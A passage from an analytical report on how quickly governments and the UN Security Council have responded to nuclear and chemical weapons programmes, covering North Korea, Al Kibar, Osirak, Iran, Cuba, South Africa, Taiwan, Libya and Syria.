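No effective response ever came, so the lag is open and has passed 26 years.

North Korea claimed that it could leave the NPT with a day's notice because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal with only one day left to run. Many governments questioned this argument, but China stopped the Security Council from considering it. In February 2003 the IAEA Board referred North Korea to the Council for the second time, having first done so in 1993 over plutonium. The Council then passed no resolution until North Korea launched seven ballistic missiles in July 2006. Koch and colleagues count that resolution as the first sanctions, though it did not cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes sanctions binding. The Council used Chapter VII in October,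 after North Korea's first nuclear test.

### How the penalty freed the plutonium

The oil was part of what North Korea received for freezing its plutonium programme, so stopping the deliveries to punish enrichment also removed one of its main reasons to keep the freeze.

North Korea could use that plutonium much sooner than it could build an enrichment plant. The used fuel at Yongbyon already held enough for five or six bombs, according to the Arms Control Association, and North Korea only had to separate it. In December 2002 it broke the IAEA's seals and announced that it would restart the frozen facilities. In January 2004, 14 months after the oil suspension, it showed a sample of plutonium metal from the stored fuel to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who was visiting Yongbyon as a private citizen. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, also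 used plutonium.

Hecker later became a leading critic of the American decision. The Berggruen Institute's *We are teetering on the edge of a hinge point with North Korea* sets out the critics' view that the Bush administration should have fixed the Agreed Framework's flaws instead of ending it. In October 2002 North Korea had no nuclear weapons, less than a few kilograms of separated plutonium, and probably no highly enriched uranium. It had stopped launching long-range missiles. Its centrifuge programme was only beginning, so the United States had time to negotiate, and North Korea had indicated that it wanted to.

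However, the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* records President Bush saying in March 2003 that the United States had honoured the agreement while North Korea was enriching uranium. On this view, continuing to send oil would have meant rewarding a government that was breaking its promises, and the freeze would have mattered less each year as North Korea added centrifuges. The CIA reported in November 2002 that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough material for at least two bombs a year by the middle of the decade.

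Later evidence supports parts of both views. North Korea did build a centrifuge plant, so the suspicion was sound and the freeze alone would not have kept it from the bomb indefinitely. But no one has found a plant that fits the CIA's timetable, whereas North Korea was using the plutonium within months. The freeze also did lasting damage to the plutonium programme. A larger reactor that was nearly finished in the mid-1990s decayed beyond use, and Hecker saw cranes dismantling it in 2010. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea could eventually have separated 30 bombs' worth of plutonium a year without the freeze.

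It is harder to know whether North Korea would have kept the freeze if the oil had continued, or used the time to enrich more uranium. Either way, the choice of penalty probably did more harm than the speed of the response. The United States could have responded to the enrichment separately and kept the inspectors at Yongbyon. It had no second measure ready in case North Korea expelled them, and the Security Council did not supply one.

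### An estimate that was too high, then too low

In 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the American intelligence agencies' senior official on North Korea, told the Senate that the agencies had had high confidence in 2002 that the country was buying what it needed for a production-scale enrichment programme. By 2007 their confidence that the programme still existed had fallen to "the mid-confidence level" (KPBS, 2007). The Congressional Research Service (2007) noted that officials did not know where the programme was based.

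DeTrani had not withdrawn the original charge and still had high confidence that North Korea had tried to acquire enrichment technology. Pakistan's president had confirmed that the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan gave North Korea 12 to 20 complete centrifuges, along with designs and parts. State Department officials thought North Korea had bought components for thousands more but could not tell whether it had assembled them.

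This uncertainty weakened the American position in the Six-Party Talks with North Korea, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. North Korea had promised at the talks in 2005 to abandon all its nuclear programmes. In June 2008 the United States accepted a North Korean declaration that left out enrichment, and told Congress it would take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Two former American officials have since reported that the declaration's pages carried traces of enriched uranium. The talks collapsed later in 2008 because North Korea refused the verification measures the United States wanted.

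North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009, after the Council condemned a satellite launch. That June it publicly admitted for the first time that it had an enrichment programme, according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. Even then, many officials and analysts doubted that the programme was more than rudimentary.

On 12 November 2010 North Korea took Hecker and two colleagues to a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Hecker had expected a few dozen centrifuges. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes two long halls, which the plant's chief engineer said held 2,000. The engineer said that construction had begun in April 2009, the month the inspectors left, and had ended a few days before the visit. North Korea had put the centrifuges in a building where it used to make reactor fuel, and which Hecker had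 entered in February 2008. Nobody outside the country had noticed the change, although Yongbyon was its most closely watched site.

The engineer said the plant made low-enriched uranium for a new power reactor. Hecker calculated that it could produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year if its centrifuges were rearranged. He worried most about a possible second plant elsewhere. Iran had taken about 20 years to reach a similar scale, and North Korea claimed to have done it in 19 months.

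The IAEA later found evidence that the violation began before the American accusation. *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report* (Albright and Brannan, 2011) summarises the agency's conclusion that a cylinder of uranium gas shipped to Libya in 2001 "very likely" came from North Korea. This implies that North Korea could make the gas before 2001 and had not declared the work. When American officials first made this claim about the cylinder in 2005, some of their colleagues and some IAEA sources were sceptical.

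The surprise of 2010 was an underestimate, which is the more common kind of error. Alex Bollfrass, who compared Cold War intelligence estimates with what governments had been building, wrote in Good Authority that underestimates of nuclear programmes have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He also found that estimates were better where the IAEA inspected more thoroughly. Expelling the inspectors stopped them from checking North Korea's plutonium and, if that finding holds there, also made its uranium enrichment harder to detect.

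### From test to resolution

The Security Council reacted much faster to North Korea's nuclear tests than to suspicions about its enrichment programme. It unanimously adopted a sanctions resolution after each of the six tests.

| Nuclear test | Resolution | Adopted | Days from test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718 | 14 October 2006 | 5 |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874 | 12 June 2009 | 18 |
| 12 February 2013 | 2094 | 7 March 2013 | 23 |
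| 6 January 2016 | 2270 | 2 March 2016 | 56 |
| 9 September 2016 | 2321 | 30 November 2016 | 82 |
| 3 September 2017 | 2375 | 11 September 2017 | 8 |

The median time from a North Korean nuclear test to a Council resolution is 20.5 days, which is fast for an international body. North Korea announced its tests, which helped because the Council did not have to argue about secret evidence. The Council passed the first resolution without waiting for proof, and the text, in the Nautilus Institute's *Full Text of United Nations Security Council Measure 1718*, refers only to North Korea's "claim" to have tested a weapon.

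The Council took longer to act as the sanctions grew, at least until 2017. In 2006 it banned trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries, and these bans cost other countries little. In 2016 the United States wanted to restrict North Korea's ordinary trade, especially its coal exports, nearly all of which went to China. The United States and China negotiated for almost eight weeks over the first round of sanctions that year and almost twelve over the second.

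In September 2017 the Council voted eight days after the nuclear test, although the sanctions were heavier still. The test was North Korea's most powerful, and it came two months after the country's first tests of intercontinental missiles. The Council had also passed another set of sanctions only a month earlier, so its members had recently debated the same issues. The United States also dropped its demand for a complete oil embargo.

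Measuring the Council's response time from a nuclear test makes the response look faster than it was, because by then the state has already built a bomb and the chance to prevent it has passed. The first vote came 5 days after the explosion but 44 months after the Board's second referral.

### What the votes achieved

North Korea tested again after each of the first five resolutions, between six months and almost four years later. The gaps were shortest after the two resolutions that took longest to negotiate. The UN's *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011) concluded that sanctions had "clearly not stopped" the nuclear programme, though they had made it harder and more expensive.

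Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, estimate that North Korea had enough material for 4 to 6 bombs at the end of 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020. The estimates are rough, especially for uranium. By 2020 uranium enrichment, which the United States had tried to stop in 2002, had become North Korea's main source of bomb material. The country's stock of highly enriched uranium, perhaps 650 to 900 kilograms, would have been enough for several times as many bombs as its plutonium.

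Koch and colleagues blame weak enforcement and unequal stakes. They write that the sanctions cut most of North Korea's economic ties but not the most important ones, those with China. The government got by on Chinese trade and the black market, and accepted severe hardship for its people. The government thought its survival depended on the weapons, and no country on the Council had as much at stake in removing them.

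North Korea's last nuclear test so far was in September 2017, but this is weak evidence that the fastest of the later votes worked. North Korea announced a halt to testing in April 2018, during a period of diplomacy with the United States. By then it had reportedly tested a hydrogen bomb, and it went on producing nuclear material and warheads afterwards.

### Sanctions without the Council's support

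The Council is no longer unanimous on North Korea. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions that the United States had proposed after a series of missile launches. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had reported on violations since 2009. Eleven countries set up their own monitoring team that year, but it has no UN mandate.

The sanctions are still legally in force, as the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) stresses. It also condemns Russia's military cooperation with North Korea, which breaks resolutions that Russia voted for. Russian officials now call North Korea's denuclearisation a "closed issue". North Korea launched ballistic missiles at least three times in August 2026.

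Detection has meanwhile improved, even without inspectors. North Korea began building a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon in December 2024, according to CSIS, and by June 2025 the IAEA's Director General had told the Board that it resembled a known enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Kim Jong Un unveiled the finished plant a year later. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) reports his statement that North Korea had more than doubled its capacity to make weapons-grade material in five years, and cites an estimate of about 60 warheads. Unlike in 2010, the outside world detected the plant before North Korea unveiled it, and had a year to act.

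The IAEA confirmed the location by matching state media photographs of Kim's visit with satellite images. In a report of 28 August 2026, described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026), the agency calculated that the building could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. The plant Hecker saw had six. The agency added that an annex at Kangson seemed to have started work in January.

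VERTIC, a British research group on verification, puts North Korea's total capacity at more than eleven times that of the plant Hecker visited. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports that this could yield about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. That is enough for roughly 13 bombs by the IAEA's measure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb.

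In mid-September 2026, North Korea began another extension to the original Yongbyon plant and finished the exterior by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). That September, the IAEA's member states expressed "growing concern". Kim Jong-un's sister, Kim Yo-jong, responded that the country's nuclear status was "absolute".

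## Al Kibar and other strikes on nuclear sites

While the United States was negotiating with North Korea over its nuclear programme, North Korean specialists were helping Syria build a reactor in the desert at Al Kibar. The reactor was of a type suited to making plutonium and had no power lines to carry electricity away. Syria's safeguards agreement obliged it to report any planned nuclear facility to the IAEA, as Director General Mohamed ElBaradei pointed out in remarks reported by VOA, but Syria never reported this one. Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007.

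### Who knew what, and when

In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American intelligence officials said construction had probably begun in 2001, though The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* gives 2002. By 2003 they judged that North Korea and Syria were probably cooperating on nuclear work, but they did not know where. In 2005 they received information about a joint project in eastern Syria, searched satellite images, and found a large building they could not explain. Syria had already disguised the reactor's outline with thin outer walls and a false roof, and the images showed no cooling system.

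Israeli accounts differ on when the suspicions began. In 2018 the Israeli military said it had monitored the project for two years before the strike, according to WGBH's *Israel acknowledges having bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* (2018). *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (Shoval and Limor, 2018) dates the first suspicions to 2006. It quotes Amos Yadlin, then head of military intelligence, who recalled that the first searches found nothing and that many colleagues thought looking for a Syrian programme was a waste of time when Iran was the main worry.

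Makovsky (2012) based his account in *The Silent Strike* on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. In early March 2007 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, obtained about three dozen photographs taken inside the building. They showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon.

| Event | Date | Months from strike |
|---|---|---|
| Construction begins (start) | About 2001 | −80 to −68 |
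| American analysts notice the building (detection) | 2005 | −32 to −20 |
| Israel obtains the interior photographs (judgement) | Early March 2007 | −6 |
| Israel tells the United States | 18 April 2007 | −5 |
| President Bush declines to attack | 13 July 2007 | −2 |
| Syria finishes the visible parts of the cooling system | Early August 2007 | −1 |
| Israel destroys the reactor (effective response) | 6 September 2007 | 0 |
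| The United States discloses the reactor (public charge) | 24 April 2008 | 8 |
| IAEA inspectors visit the site | June 2008 | 9 |

The strike came six months after the photographs, so governments acted quickly once they understood what they were looking at. But it came about six years after construction began, and Syria was getting closer to a working reactor that whole time. Under the strict definition of detection, the response lag was 20 to 32 months, and for most of that time American analysts were looking at the reactor without recognising it.

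### How the six months went

Israel spent about six weeks examining the evidence before telling the United States. Bush refused to attack twelve weeks later, and Israel struck eight weeks after that. Israel therefore spent almost half of the six months waiting for the American decision.

American officials used that time partly to check the evidence. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, said in a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) that a group of officers started working overtime on the case in April 2007 and continued for months. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes two much shorter reviews by independent groups. An outside specialist, who was not told where the building was, identified it within a few days as a North Korean reactor. A group of CIA analysts spent about a week trying to prove that it was something else, and the best alternative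 they found was a fake reactor.

It was harder to show what the reactor was for. Nobody had found a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium, or any sign of work on a warhead. Hayden told Bush that he had high confidence the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme. Hayden later explained in *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (Bangor Daily News, 2011) that he believed the reactor was for weapons and could think of no other use for it. He had said "low confidence" because he had little direct evidence. But Bush told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign state unless his intelligence agencies said the reactor was part of a weapons programme.

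The agencies' mistake over Iraq in 2002 made everyone more careful. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear proliferation, thought the agencies had drawn the wrong conclusion about Al Kibar. In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), he asked why the failure to find a reprocessing plant was reassuring, since Syria might have hidden one. Waiting to find the plant could have allowed the reactor to start.

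Bush had other reasons to refuse. American troops were already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice feared a wider war and wanted to protect the talks with North Korea. According to Abrams, then a White House official, Rice proposed informing the IAEA and demanding that Syria halt work and admit inspectors at once. If Syria refused, the United States would go to the Security Council.

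Olmert feared that Syria would use the talks to stall until the reactor was running. The IAEA's later record supports this fear, since its Board took until June 2011 to find Syria in non-compliance, even though the reactor was already gone. The American plan might have moved faster, because Bush's officials had considered backing diplomacy with a threat of force. But it would also have revealed to Syria that others knew about the reactor, making a later strike harder. Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment described the American record on North Korea and Pakistan to Makovsky as "too early, too early—oops—too late".

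### A deadline set by the method

Israel wanted to act before the reactor started, because bombing it afterwards could spread radioactive material into the Euphrates. An Israeli intelligence report of 30 March 2007, quoted by Daily Sabah (2018), estimated that at worst the reactor would start in about a year. Israel later expected it to start by the end of 2007. American officials thought the reactor could start at any time from early August, although weeks or months of testing were likely.

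The strike came almost four months before the reactor would have started by Israel's later estimate, but perhaps only weeks before by the American estimate. If Israel had obtained the photographs in September and taken just as long to act, it would have struck in March 2008, probably after the reactor had started.

Hayden thought the Americans would soon have identified the reactor even without the photographs. In his speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk, he said the cooling pipes that Syria laid to the river in the spring of 2007 would have left little doubt. But the Americans would then have had less time to check the evidence and decide how to respond.

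Syria would still have been some way from a bomb when the reactor started. Hayden estimated that the reactor would have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs within a year of starting, according to The New York Sun's *CIA Chief Says Syria Reactor Could Make Two Bombs*. Syria would then have had to separate the plutonium. The deadline came from the danger of bombing a working reactor, though Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, argued in cabinet that a careful attack soon after start-up would not contaminate the river. The response window therefore depended partly on which response governments were considering. Inspections or sanctions could have continued after start-up, but with a much weaker threat of force behind them.

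### One state's decision

Israel alone decided to strike. American officials said that Israel had not asked for a "green light" and that they had not given one, but Bush did not try to stop the attack. Israel did not need a vote by the IAEA Board or the UN Security Council, but its own security cabinet had to approve the strike, and it met about six times over five weeks. Barak wanted to wait until the army was better prepared for a war with Syria, and the cabinet did not vote to strike until 5 September.

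Israel and the United States then kept quiet, so that President Bashar al-Assad could deny having had a reactor and would feel less pressure to retaliate. Syria did not retaliate. Because of the silence, the IAEA learned of the site only in April 2008, more than seven months after the strike. By then Syria had blown up the ruins, removed equipment and buried the remains. Syria let inspectors in for a single day that June.

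The strike appears to have been effective. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) described the reactor as "damaged beyond repair", and no replacement has been found. It is less clear what else Syria had. When Makovsky wrote in 2012, nobody had found a reprocessing plant, but Syria had not let anyone look for one.

### Osirak, 1981

Israel had faced a similar deadline in Iraq. France agreed in 1975 to supply the Osirak reactor, and Israel bombed it on 7 June 1981, five to six years later, before it started operating. Iraq had declared the reactor and accepted IAEA safeguards on it, so the strike was not a response to a known violation. Israel attacked because it believed Iraq meant to use the reactor for weapons. Abrams (2025) recalls in *America's Long Road from Osirak to Fordow* that the United States had no warning of the attack. The Security Council condemned Israel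 12 days after the strike, faster than it has usually acted against states that break their nuclear obligations.

The bombing destroyed the reactor, and Shoval and Limor note that people later credited it with keeping nuclear weapons out of the 1991 Gulf War. But Iraq worked secretly on uranium enrichment for most of the 1980s, and inspectors did not uncover this work until after that war. Historians still disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or pushed Iraq into a more determined effort. Either way, the strike destroyed a reactor that inspectors could monitor, and the enrichment program that followed was much harder to detect.

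### Iran, June 2025 and after

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites one day after the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance, but almost 23 years after an opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran's programme grew by adding centrifuges and enriched uranium. It had no single deadline like the start-up of a reactor, so a decision was easier to put off.

The campaign lasted 12 days, and the United States joined in. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reported an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. The institute concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed at Iran's three enrichment sites, leaving "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants. The attacks also severely damaged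 Iran's ability to make new centrifuges.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, published five months after the June strikes, identifies two key sites that the attackers did not hit. One was a complex under Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, which Iran may have meant for centrifuge work or uranium storage. The other, at Parchin, might have had a link to weapons development. Iran had meanwhile begun clearing and fortifying some of the bombed sites.

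The second campaign began on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first ended. In June 2025 President Trump's administration had said Iran's main nuclear facilities were "obliterated". According to Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026), Trump justified the new attacks by saying that Iran had posed an imminent nuclear threat. The targets were much broader than in the first campaign. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* lists Iran's leadership, military bases and missile factories as well as what remained of the nuclear programme.

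The new strikes hit entrances to the underground plant at Natanz, but satellite images showed little further damage to the enrichment plants, according to The Jerusalem Post. The attackers concentrated on sites linked to building the weapon itself. One was a partly underground complex where, according to the Israeli military, scientists were developing key components. If so, Iran had resumed weapons work within nine months of the first strikes, though the public evidence comes largely from Israel, which was bombing the site.

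### Did the strikes on Iran work?

In the summer of 2025, American intelligence judged that the first campaign had set Iran back by up to about a year. Its estimate of the time Iran would need to build a weapon was unchanged in May 2026, according to Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026). The second campaign, which had begun more than two months earlier, had apparently added nothing to that time. Significant further damage to Iran's nuclear program would require destroying or removing the enriched uranium.

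Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent could supply up to ten bombs if enriched further. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. By June 2026, the Agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether Iran had stopped enriching (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026). In November, Murphy reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had complained that the Agency had been unable to track the stockpile for a year and a half.

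Iran might also still have a plant for enriching uranium. Reuters reported that diplomats think its newest plant, which inspectors have not yet located, may be in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets of the June 2025 strikes.

The strikes therefore lengthened the time Iran would need to make a bomb, but made it harder to notice if Iran started. The 2015 nuclear deal had also kept Iran about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb, but inspectors were there to see if it began trying to get there. After the strikes, much of the extra time could pass before a government knew Iran had started.

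Bombing worked better in Syria because almost everything Syria was known to need for its nuclear program was in one unfinished, unfueled building. Iran had two decades of experience, several sites and a stock of nuclear material small enough to move. The strikes have not yet denied Iran the benefit of its nuclear work, so the response lag has not ended. In November 2026, Trump saw no need for a nuclear deal and Iranian officials refused to send the uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

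## Programmes stopped quickly without a strike

Israel destroyed the reactor at Al Kibar six months after recognising it, but governments have stopped other programmes in weeks without bombing. Five cases were especially fast.

| Case | Usual starting date | Pledge or order to stop | Days | Was an agreement broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | 14 October 1962 (aerial photographs) | 28 October 1962 | 14 | No |
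| South Africa's test site | 6 August 1977 (Soviet warning to the United States) | 23 August 1977, at the latest | 17 | No |
| Taiwan's plutonium plant | January 1988 (informant leaves Taiwan) | 24 March 1988, at the latest | At most 83 | Yes, promises to the United States |
| Libya's nuclear programme | 4 October 2003 (seizure of centrifuge parts) | 19 December 2003 | 76 | Yes, its safeguards agreement |
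| Syria's chemical weapons | 21 August 2013 (sarin attack) | 27 September 2013 | 37 | Possession broke no treaty; use probably did |

Only the Cuban figure is measured from actual detection. In the other cases, some foreign government already knew of the activity weeks or years before the usual starting date.

### Cuba, October 1962

No treaty barred Soviet missiles from Cuba, and the United States had agreed in 1959 to put fifteen nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles in Turkey, as Chang and Kornbluh (1998) record. But the Soviet Union had lied about its missiles. On 18 October Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told President Kennedy in person that there were none on the island, according to Atomic Archive's *Timeline of the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

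Photographs from 29 August, now at the National Security Archive, show no construction at San Cristobal, Cuba, so the missile site there was less than seven weeks old when an American U-2 spy plane photographed it on 14 October. Analysts recognised the launchers the next day. Kennedy then debated with his advisers in secret until 22 October, when he announced a naval "quarantine" to stop more weapons reaching the island. On 25 October the American ambassador confronted the Soviet delegation at the Security Council.

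The United States was also preparing to bomb the sites and invade. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove the Jupiters. Dickinson College's timeline dates the talks about the secret promise to 27 October, the day a missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba.

Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so the Americans counted the missiles from aircraft as Soviet ships carried them away. They lifted the quarantine on 20 November, after Khrushchev had also agreed to withdraw bombers. Short-range Soviet nuclear warheads, which American intelligence did not know about, stayed in Cuba until December. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* argues that the nuclear crisis lasted 59 days instead of 13.

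### South Africa's test site, August 1977

South Africa had not joined the NPT. It had signed the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but the two shafts it drilled in the Kalahari desert were for underground tests, which that treaty allowed.

A Soviet satellite photographed the site on 3 and 4 July 1977, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Geolocating the Kalahari Test Site* (2015), although a South African officer who spied for Moscow later claimed to have been the source. Counting from the photographs, the response took 51 days. The Soviet Union spent the first month checking, then delivered a warning from Leonid Brezhnev to Washington on 6 August.

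Two days later Warren Christopher, the acting US Secretary of State, told President Carter that there was "no evidence" of a test site (Christopher 1977, in *South African Nuclear Development*). American intelligence then examined the location independently, and by 13 August the State Department thought it was probably a test site, though a draft cable called the evidence "not entirely conclusive". *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* (Farley 1977) proposed demanding an immediate inspection and ending all nuclear cooperation if South Africa refused. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked France to join in, since France and the United States were South Africa's main nuclear suppliers.

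The Americans then ran short of time, because a conference against apartheid was due to open in Lagos on 22 August and they expected demands there for much harsher action. On 19 August the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977) told the embassy not to insist on an inspection and to "take South Africa's word". South Africa had to say that it did not have or intend to develop nuclear explosives, that the site was not for testing them, and that it would never test one. Carter (1977) announced these assurances in *The President's News Conference* on 23 August. Much of the speed came from the decision not to insist on an inspection.

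South Africa's first two assurances were false. Stumpf (1995), who headed its Atomic Energy Corporation, confirmed that the government had prepared the site for a test and abandoned the site that August on the head of government's direct order. But the planned test was a rehearsal with depleted uranium, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The country had no highly enriched uranium until January 1978. It put some of that uranium into a device in November 1979 and eventually completed six bombs. In 1987 its engineers went back to inspect the shafts and built a shed over one of them.

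The day before Carter's announcement, the State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977) warned that the purpose of the site "remains unresolved" and that South Africa was still on the threshold of a weapon. Brzezinski (1977), in *Information Items*, summarised an intelligence assessment that no foreseeable circumstances would end the programme and that no credible Western threat was likely to deter a test. The programme did continue for another twelve years, but the assessment was probably too pessimistic about deterrence, since nobody has proved that South Africa ever tested a bomb.

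The United States kept checking with satellites. It also used a camera hidden in an embassy aircraft until South Africa discovered the camera in April 1979. The bomb programme did not end until February 1990, 151 months after the Soviet photographs. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, De Klerk (1993) attributed the decision mainly to the end of the Cold War and of the fighting in Angola, but also said the bombs had become an obstacle to foreign relations.

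### Taiwan's plutonium plant, 1988

Taiwan depended on the United States for its security. Even so, the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* shows that American officials had to confront it secretly in 1976, 1977 and 1978. Taiwan publicly promised not to develop nuclear weapons or acquire the technology to reprocess used fuel. By April 1977 it had closed a heavy-water reactor project and a laboratory for handling radioactive material, according to the Taipei Times (2007).

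In the 1980s Taiwan secretly began building another plant to separate plutonium. According to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019), the aim was to be able to make a bomb within a few months of deciding to, presumably too fast for Washington or Beijing to intervene.

Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a leading engineer in the programme, was passing its secrets to the CIA. The United States got him out of the country in January 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that by 24 March, Taiwan had stopped construction of the plant and shut down a reactor under American pressure. Taiwan also handed over its heavy water. The plant would have broken Taiwan's commitments to the United States, but it is less clear that an unfinished plant broke the NPT, which Taiwan had ratified in 1970.

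Nobody has published when Chang first reported the plant, so the true lag is unknown, but it is certainly longer than the lag in the table. The United States could also act quickly because it had been preparing for a decade. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* notes that Washington had tried to remove the research reactor's used fuel and had kept track of Taiwanese scientists by cooperating with them on permitted work.

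### Libya, October to December 2003

In late September 2003, American and British intelligence learned that a German freighter, the BBC China, was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003). The German government and the shipping company helped divert it to Taranto in Italy. Investigators searched it there on 4 October and confiscated five containers, according to a Malaysian police report published by Iran Watch. On 19 December, Libya renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and missiles with a range of more than 300 kilometres.

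Libya had already been in secret talks about its weapons for six months when the seizure took place, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean* (2004). The Acronym Institute traces secret contacts back to the period after January 2001, when a court convicted a Libyan of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Counted from then, the process took almost three years.

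American officials called the seizure only one factor in Libya's decision. One explanation given at a U.S. Senate hearing (2004) was the American display of military power in Iraq. Libya preferred to credit careful diplomacy, and it expected economic and political benefits, including an end to sanctions. The cargo at least made the enrichment programme very hard to deny. American and British experts visited Libya in October and early December, before the public announcement, and the Arms Control Association reports that they saw dozens of sites.

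The Americans checked Libya's promise by removing the programme from the country. They moved more than 55,000 pounds of equipment and documents to Tennessee, and a ship carrying 500 tonnes more left on 6 March 2004, according to BBC News' *Libya ships out last WMD parts* (2004). That was 154 days after the seizure. The same month, a shipment of centrifuge parts that Western agencies had missed arrived in Libya. The IAEA learned of it from Libya, according to Business Recorder. Libya was less honest about chemical weapons. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government declared mustard-filled shells that he had kept back.

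### Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 to 2014

The Syrian timetable starts on 21 August 2013, when rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed large numbers of people near Damascus. Other governments had known about Syria's chemical weapons stockpile for years, and Syria had acknowledged it in July 2012. Keeping the stockpile broke no treaty, because the Chemical Weapons Convention did not bind Syria until 14 October 2013. Syria was already a party to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers civil wars.

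The United States and France threatened air strikes. President Obama said on 31 August that he would ask Congress to authorise them, and on 14 September the United States and Russia, Syria's most powerful ally, agreed on a plan to eliminate the weapons by mid-2014, according to Middle East Eye's chronology. UN investigators confirmed the use of sarin two days later. Syria blamed the rebels, but the plan did not depend on who had fired the rockets, because nobody disputed that Syria owned the stockpile. On 27 September the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2118* (2013) made disarmament binding.

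Inspectors from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out the plan together. By 31 October Syria had destroyed its declared production equipment, but the first shipment of chemicals did not leave until 7 January 2014. On 4 June the head of the OPCW-UN Joint Mission warned that Syria would miss the 30 June deadline for destroying its arsenal, with 7.2 per cent of the declared material still at one site. The last of it left later that month, ten months after the attack. An American ship then destroyed 600 tonnes in 42 days, so moving the chemicals out of a country at war took much longer than destroying them.

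All of this applied to what Syria had declared. Syria kept undeclared stocks, and international investigators later found it responsible for further attacks, as the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Syrian Chemical Weapons Activity, 2012-2022* records. These attacks clearly broke the resolution and the convention. The Council had said in 2013 that it would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria did not comply, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Russia had helped to disarm Syria when American bombing seemed close, but shielded it from sanctions after that threat had receded.

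### Conditions behind the speed

Each of these governments faced a powerful state that could soon hurt it, by force or by withdrawing support. South Africa gave up the least. It faced the weakest pressure, partly because the United States had already cut off fuel for its research reactor in 1976. North Korea in 2002 had no patron willing to force it to stop, and its enrichment programme continued. But pressure alone is not enough. Taiwan resumed plutonium work within about a decade of giving in, and Iran has kept its enriched uranium through two bombing campaigns.

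Clear evidence also helped, especially in Cuba and Libya. The 9M729 dispute lacked it, at least in public, which made denial easier. Yet the Krasnoyarsk radar was in plain view and still took six years to resolve, while South Africa abandoned its site on evidence that American officials thought inconclusive. Good evidence shortens arguments about the facts, but it does much less to move a government that knows it is in violation and is holding out for better terms.

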